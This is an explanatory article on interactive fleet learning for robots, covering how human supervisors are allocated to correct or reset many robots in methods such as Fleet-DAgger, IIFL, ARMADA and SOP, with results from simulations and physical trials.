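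Longer resets also reduced the return. If each reset took 500 steps instead of five, the trained humanoids' 289 resets would occupy more than 14 supervisors. Real resets can be that slow when field staff have to drive to the robot. Fleet-DAgger also lets any supervisor steer or reset a robot. A remote operator can't lift a fallen robot, so a real company needs separate remote and field teams, and free staff on one team can't fill in for the other.

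### Two people and four robot arms

The researchers tested each rule on four physical robot arms at two sites half a mile apart, in three runs of 250 steps. Each arm had to push a small cube across a board to a target, choosing one of four directions at each step. Two of the researchers steered the arms over the internet when asked, and moved the cube by hand when it hit the edge or got out of reach.

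C.U.R. completed the most tasks, with the fewest resets, the least idle time and the highest return on human effort, but only by a small margin. The researchers give two reasons for the small margin. Risk is harder to estimate from camera images than from a simulator's exact measurements, so the part of C.U.R. that distinguishes it from simpler rules worked less well. The uncertainty score also worked better with the simulated supervisors than with people.

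If a cube has to go up and to the right, a person may sometimes push it up first and sometimes push it right first. A policy that has learned this perfectly gives each push a 50% chance. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit for two equally likely choices. A policy that knows nothing gives all four directions a 25% chance, for an entropy of 2 bits. The perfect policy therefore looks half as uncertain as one that guesses, and it may ask for help when either push would be fine. A simulated supervisor that always makes the same choice doesn't cause this problem.

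The trial had one person for every two robots, while the simulations had one for every ten. With so many people available, it matters less which robot gets help first. A larger trial with fewer people per robot would have tested the rules better.

### How real fleets differ

*Fleet-DAgger* assumes that people know exactly what is happening and can switch to another robot instantly. A program that receives a robot's exact position can do both. People in Bogg and Birrell's study took 13 seconds on average to respond to a car, while a time step in simulations of walking robots usually lasts a small fraction of a second. If supervisors needed five extra steps to take in the scene for each five-step intervention, ten of them could give only as much steering as five do in the simulations. Longer interventions would reduce the share of time lost to switching, but the tests of minimum steering time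 suggest that robots would learn less from each step.

When an agent in Michigan wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus's signals were off, the answer affected that car and the vehicle behind it. Mistakes matter more in a fleet that trains on its operators' answers, because a wrong answer can also teach other robots to make the same mistake. The simulated supervisors made few mistakes, so the experiments don't show how quickly a fleet could unlearn one.

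The robots in the simulations also never got in each other's way, and no outside event made them all fail at once, unlike Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout. Even robots that work separately can fail from a common cause. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 30 faults during a day of training with 96 real robots. Many came close together, so they amounted to 19 separate events. In one, a computer ran out of memory, and four robots stopped within two minutes and did not return to work that day.

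The shared policy can also cause many robots to fail or ask for help at once. Every robot in a learning fleet gets the same update, so an update that makes the policy worse at something may affect them all. Sending updates to a few robots first would limit the damage, but the rest would wait longer for improvements.

### Supervisors who do things differently

Fleet-DAgger assumes that all supervisors would do the same thing in the same situation. *IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption. For example, one person may steer a robot 30 degrees to the left around an obstacle, while another steers 30 degrees to the right. A policy that learns to output a single movement may average the two and drive straight into the obstacle.

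Implicit Interactive Fleet Learning (IIFL) instead learns an *energy* for every possible movement, with lower energy for better ones. It chooses each movement with probability proportional to e^(−energy), so left and right can both be likely while straight ahead remains unlikely.

This requires a new way to measure uncertainty. If two copies of the policy know that both directions are fine, one may happen to go left and the other right, and a measure based on their chosen movements would treat this as disagreement. Datta and colleagues compare the probabilities that the two copies give to all movements, using a quantity called the Jeffreys divergence. With p and q as the two copies' probabilities for a movement, it is

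the sum over all movements of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

If both copies give left and right a 50% chance each, the divergence is 0, whichever way they go. If one gives left 90% and right 10% while the other does the reverse, the divergence is 0.8 × ln 9 + 0.8 × ln 9, or about 3.5, and the robot asks for help. The calculation is practical because it needs only the differences between energies, so the software doesn't have to add up e^(−energy) over every possible movement to find the exact probabilities.

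#### Tests with supervisors who disagree

In a simulation of 100 robot arms stacking cubes, Datta and colleagues divided ten scripted supervisors into four groups that gripped the cube in different ways. The fleet using IIFL stacked 27 cubes on average, compared with seven for the earlier type of policy. When IIFL's policy got help at random moments, it stacked none. With two groups of supervisors instead of four, the averages were 18 and nine, so IIFL's advantage seemed to grow when supervisors disagreed more, though individual runs varied a lot. The policies didn't learn during the test, so it measured how well the robots used recorded demonstrations and help on the spot, but not whether they needed less help afterwards.

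The robots did learn in a trial with four real arms and two people. The arms had to push a cube around an obstacle, and when both routes were equally long, one person always chose clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Each method ran three times, for 150 steps each time.

| Method | Tasks completed | Hard resets | Return on human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-movement policy, demonstrations only | 2.0 | 51.0 | Not applicable |
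| Energy policy, demonstrations only | 20.3 | 35.3 | Not applicable |
| Single-movement policy with interactive learning | 7.0 | 47.3 | 0.13 |
| IIFL | 36.3 | 37.0 | 0.71 |

IIFL completed more tasks for the human effort it used, with a return on human effort more than five times that of the single-movement policy that also learned from people. But people had to reset its robots about as often as those running the energy policy that learned only from demonstrations. Datta and colleagues suspect that the runs were too short for the robots to learn to avoid collisions.

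IIFL follows the uncertainty-first rule rather than C.U.R., so fallen robots wait until no uncertain robot needs a person. It also needs much more computing. For 100 robots, computing the uncertainty scores took about a second, compared with 0.003 seconds for the older method, and choosing the robots' movements took half a second. These delays are acceptable for pushing a cube, but too long for a robot that must react to someone stepping in front of it.

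### Whether real robots come to need less help

Newer experiments use real robots and larger policies that turn camera images into movements. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of human help over time. Its software compares each robot's behavior with recorded demonstrations and calls for help when the two differ too much. Operators take the calls in the order they arrive, as they become free. After each round of work, the robots learn from the corrections.

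With ARMADA, the human intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds of tasks such as folding a towel and hanging up a mug. It fell by 8.8 points with Sirius, an earlier method that requires a person to watch each robot constantly. ARMADA's rate was higher than Sirius's in the first round because, after a failure, the robot moves back to an earlier position while a person puts the objects back in place.

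After training, the robot still made some mistakes, such as misjudging which way a mug was turned. Yu and colleagues think corrections can't fully solve this, because the robot doesn't see the scene accurately enough. If so, robots will always need some help unless their vision improves. In a separate test, three robots working in parallel received more than twice as many corrections in 20 minutes as one robot did. More corrections help the robots learn, but operators will get busier if a company adds robots faster than each robot's need for help declines.

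#### Faster learning with more robots

In *SOP* (2026), people correct several real robots while a central computer updates the robots' shared policy and sends it back to them within seconds or tens of seconds. Corrections improved performance far more than ordinary demonstrations did. Eighty more hours of demonstrations raised one policy's success rate from 58% to 61%, while three hours of learning on the job raised it from 57% to 80%. The paper describes Fleet-DAgger as a simulation-only method, but Fleet-DAgger was also tested on four physical robot arms.

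More robots also shortened the time needed to reach 80% success on a shelf-stocking task.

| Robots learning together | Minutes to reach 80% success | Total robot-minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 174 | 174 |
| 2 | 127 | 253 |
| 4 | 72 | 287 |

Four robots reached the target 2.4 times as fast as one, but used 65% more total robot time. If each robot had needed its own watcher, they would also have used 65% more human time. After three hours, the four robots had a 92.5% success rate, compared with 80.5% for one robot. A larger fleet therefore learns faster, but it saves labour only if each person can watch several robots, or if the robots then need less help for long enough to make up for the extra effort.

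In *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 two-armed robots learned from their own successes and failures as well as from people's corrections. One shared policy averaged a 95% success rate across eight tasks, including making tea and restocking groceries.

#### Ninety-six robots without corrections

*Learning from Fleet Experience* stops using human corrections after an initial stage. In that stage, people corrected the robots as in HG-DAgger, and average success on five tasks rose from 36% to 81%. But adding more robots eventually stopped helping on two tasks and worsened results on a third. The researchers suggest that people may not have been able to watch and correct so many robots, though changes in the data could also explain these results.

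The staff's corrections may also have had little room to improve the robots. When experienced staff steered the robots by hand, they succeeded in about 81% of attempts on average, about the same rate as the robots on their own.

The robots then learned from each other's successes. After a robot fails, the software takes up to three seconds of what the robot saw and did shortly before the attempt ended. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments and trains more heavily on what those robots did next. Average success rose to 97%. On the task of packing a phone and its accessories into a box, the method raised success from 79% to 98% with 96 robots. With only eight, it made the policy worse, perhaps because they produced too few successful examples to learn from.

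These robots no longer needed anyone to steer them, but people still had to decide whether each attempt had succeeded, put the objects back and watch for danger. During the one-day run, all 96 robots stopped for an hour at noon because the operators were at lunch. The fleet finished 24 attempts a minute, so people had to reset 24 scenes a minute. On average, 65 robots were working at any moment. About one of the other 31 had a fault, so around 30 were between attempts. If a person had to be at each of those robots for the whole pause, the fleet kept about 30 people busy, or one for every three robots. The number was lower if robots spent part of the pause waiting for someone.

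Some of this work was needed only because the robots were training. In a packing plant, a conveyor belt would bring the robot a new box, and nobody would have to unpack the last one. But if a robot drops a phone on the floor or breaks a plug, someone still has to go to it. Better policies make these failures less common. The number of people the plant needs then depends mostly on how long each visit takes and how many robots fail at once.
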